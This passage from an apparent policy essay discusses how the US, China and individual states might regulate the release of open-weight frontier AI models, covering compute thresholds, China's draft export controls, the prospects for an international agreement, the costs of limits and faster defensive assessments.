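|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
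| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws may miss some of the models that matter most. The EU presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and California's law covers models above 10²⁶. A common estimate of training computing is

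calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 40 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The total is 7.2 × 10²⁴, below the EU's line and about a fourteenth of California's, even if the model has a trillion parameters altogether. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its abilities. California's law has no such provision, and its heaviest duties, like New York's, fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out many startups.

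### What Beijing and the Chinese developers want

China's government has the most direct power over the leading open-weight developers, and it has supported open release. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, which spreads their models quickly and brings in improvements from outside users. By March 2026, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

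Beijing has also begun to prepare limits. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

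Because of the exemption, the draft would not affect K3, GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, but it matters for later models. If the final rules require a developer to get a licence before first publishing a restricted model's weights, Beijing will be able to stop a release before the weights are public, which is the only time a limit can work. It could use that power to demand safety tests or to keep valuable technology in China, or it could hardly use it. Simplified licensing suggests that officials expect to approve most open releases. The draft also favours services over downloads, because a developer could sell access abroad to a model whose weights it is not allowed to export.

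The developers also have some commercial reasons to limit release. Publishing weights wins users and prestige, but the company then competes with every host that can run the model more cheaply. The revenue clauses in the licences for K3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that Moonshot and Z.ai want more control over large commercial users. Developers will most likely continue to publish near-frontier models after offering them as a paid service for a period, but there is a growing chance that a company will keep its strongest model closed.

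Safety promises are a weaker reason to expect restraint. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, which shows that both companies take the danger, or at least the criticism, seriously. But both still published models that can build exploits or take over simulated networks, so if either has a threshold for hacking, these abilities did not cross it.

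### Could the two governments agree?

Some of the institutions needed for an agreement exist. Developers who want to offer a model to the public in China must already submit it to the Cyberspace Administration for content review. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* argues that officials could easily adapt this system to restrict models for safety reasons. The legal process may be easy to adapt, but tests for forbidden political statements do little to measure whether a model can break into a network. Beijing also wants a leading role in setting international rules. War on the Rocks describes how a Chinese vice minister in May 2026 promoted the country's part in UN-led frameworks.

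The US and Chinese governments would both lose from an engineered pandemic or from criminals who attack banks in either country. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so narrow agreements on AI are possible despite the rivalry. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests creating a neutral international agency whose test results both governments would accept.

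Trust is a larger obstacle, because each side would have to share tests that reveal what its own models can do. The American advisory on distillation says Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over them. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. The United States would also find it awkward to demand mandatory testing of Chinese open models while it exempts American ones from a voluntary scheme.

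If a developer broke an agreement by releasing weights above the threshold, anyone could detect the breach by testing them, but by then the weights would have spread too widely to recall. An agreement would therefore depend on inspection before release, which is harder to arrange than monitoring afterwards. A general limit on near-frontier weights looks unlikely in the next year or two. Shared tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, with a promise to withhold models that fail, are more plausible, because they would place little burden on developers in either country and neither government gains from spreading such knowledge.

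### The cost of limits

Effective limits on release would concentrate control of AI in fewer companies. Axios reported in July that a ban on advanced Chinese models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories of the industry letter that Microsoft published want governments to keep "the frontier plural", meaning a market with several leading developers, and to give startups and researchers more computing power. Closed models also concentrate power in the government that can command their developers. Two people told CNBC that in July the White House began deciding which organisations could use the newest American models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), although an official said the government does not approve private companies' releases. A foreign hospital or newspaper might reasonably prefer a model that the US government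 cannot stop it from using.

Limits on release would also hinder research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Much of the public knowledge about removing safeguards, filtering training data and detecting hijacking comes from experiments on open weights. Researchers could continue this work on older models, but they would learn less about the dangers of new ones. A rule could reduce this loss by giving vetted laboratories access to withheld weights, though there would be some risk of the weights being stolen.

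Limits on release would make defenders depend more on a few suppliers and their filters. This would mainly affect organisations that cannot get vetted access or cannot send their data to another company. How much this matters depends on the limit. A threshold that withheld one model in twenty would leave defenders with the other nineteen, while a ban on all Chinese weights would leave them with noticeably weaker tools.

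### Faster defence

Governments can also try to reduce the harm from a release instead of preventing it. In July the White House and private companies launched a clearinghouse to deal with software vulnerabilities. In June the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and that CISA issue security alerts about these models (CNAS, 2026). That would be much faster than AISI's results for K3.1 Pro, which appeared about a month after the weights did. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that a robust testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year, far less than the $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported in 2025.

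This approach works against attackers who use closed models, private copies or no AI, and it does not require China's consent. A 72-hour assessment can help defenders know what to expect, but it does not fix anything, and volunteers who maintain widely used software already receive more reports than they can handle. Money for maintainers and automatic updates would probably prevent more attacks than another warning. Some equipment in hospitals and power stations will remain vulnerable for years regardless of spending.

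Better defence protects less completely against biological weapons, where the most useful early barrier is probably screening DNA orders. Governments don't need help from Moonshot or Z.ai to require this of companies that make DNA, but an attacker can look for a supplier in a country that doesn't require it.
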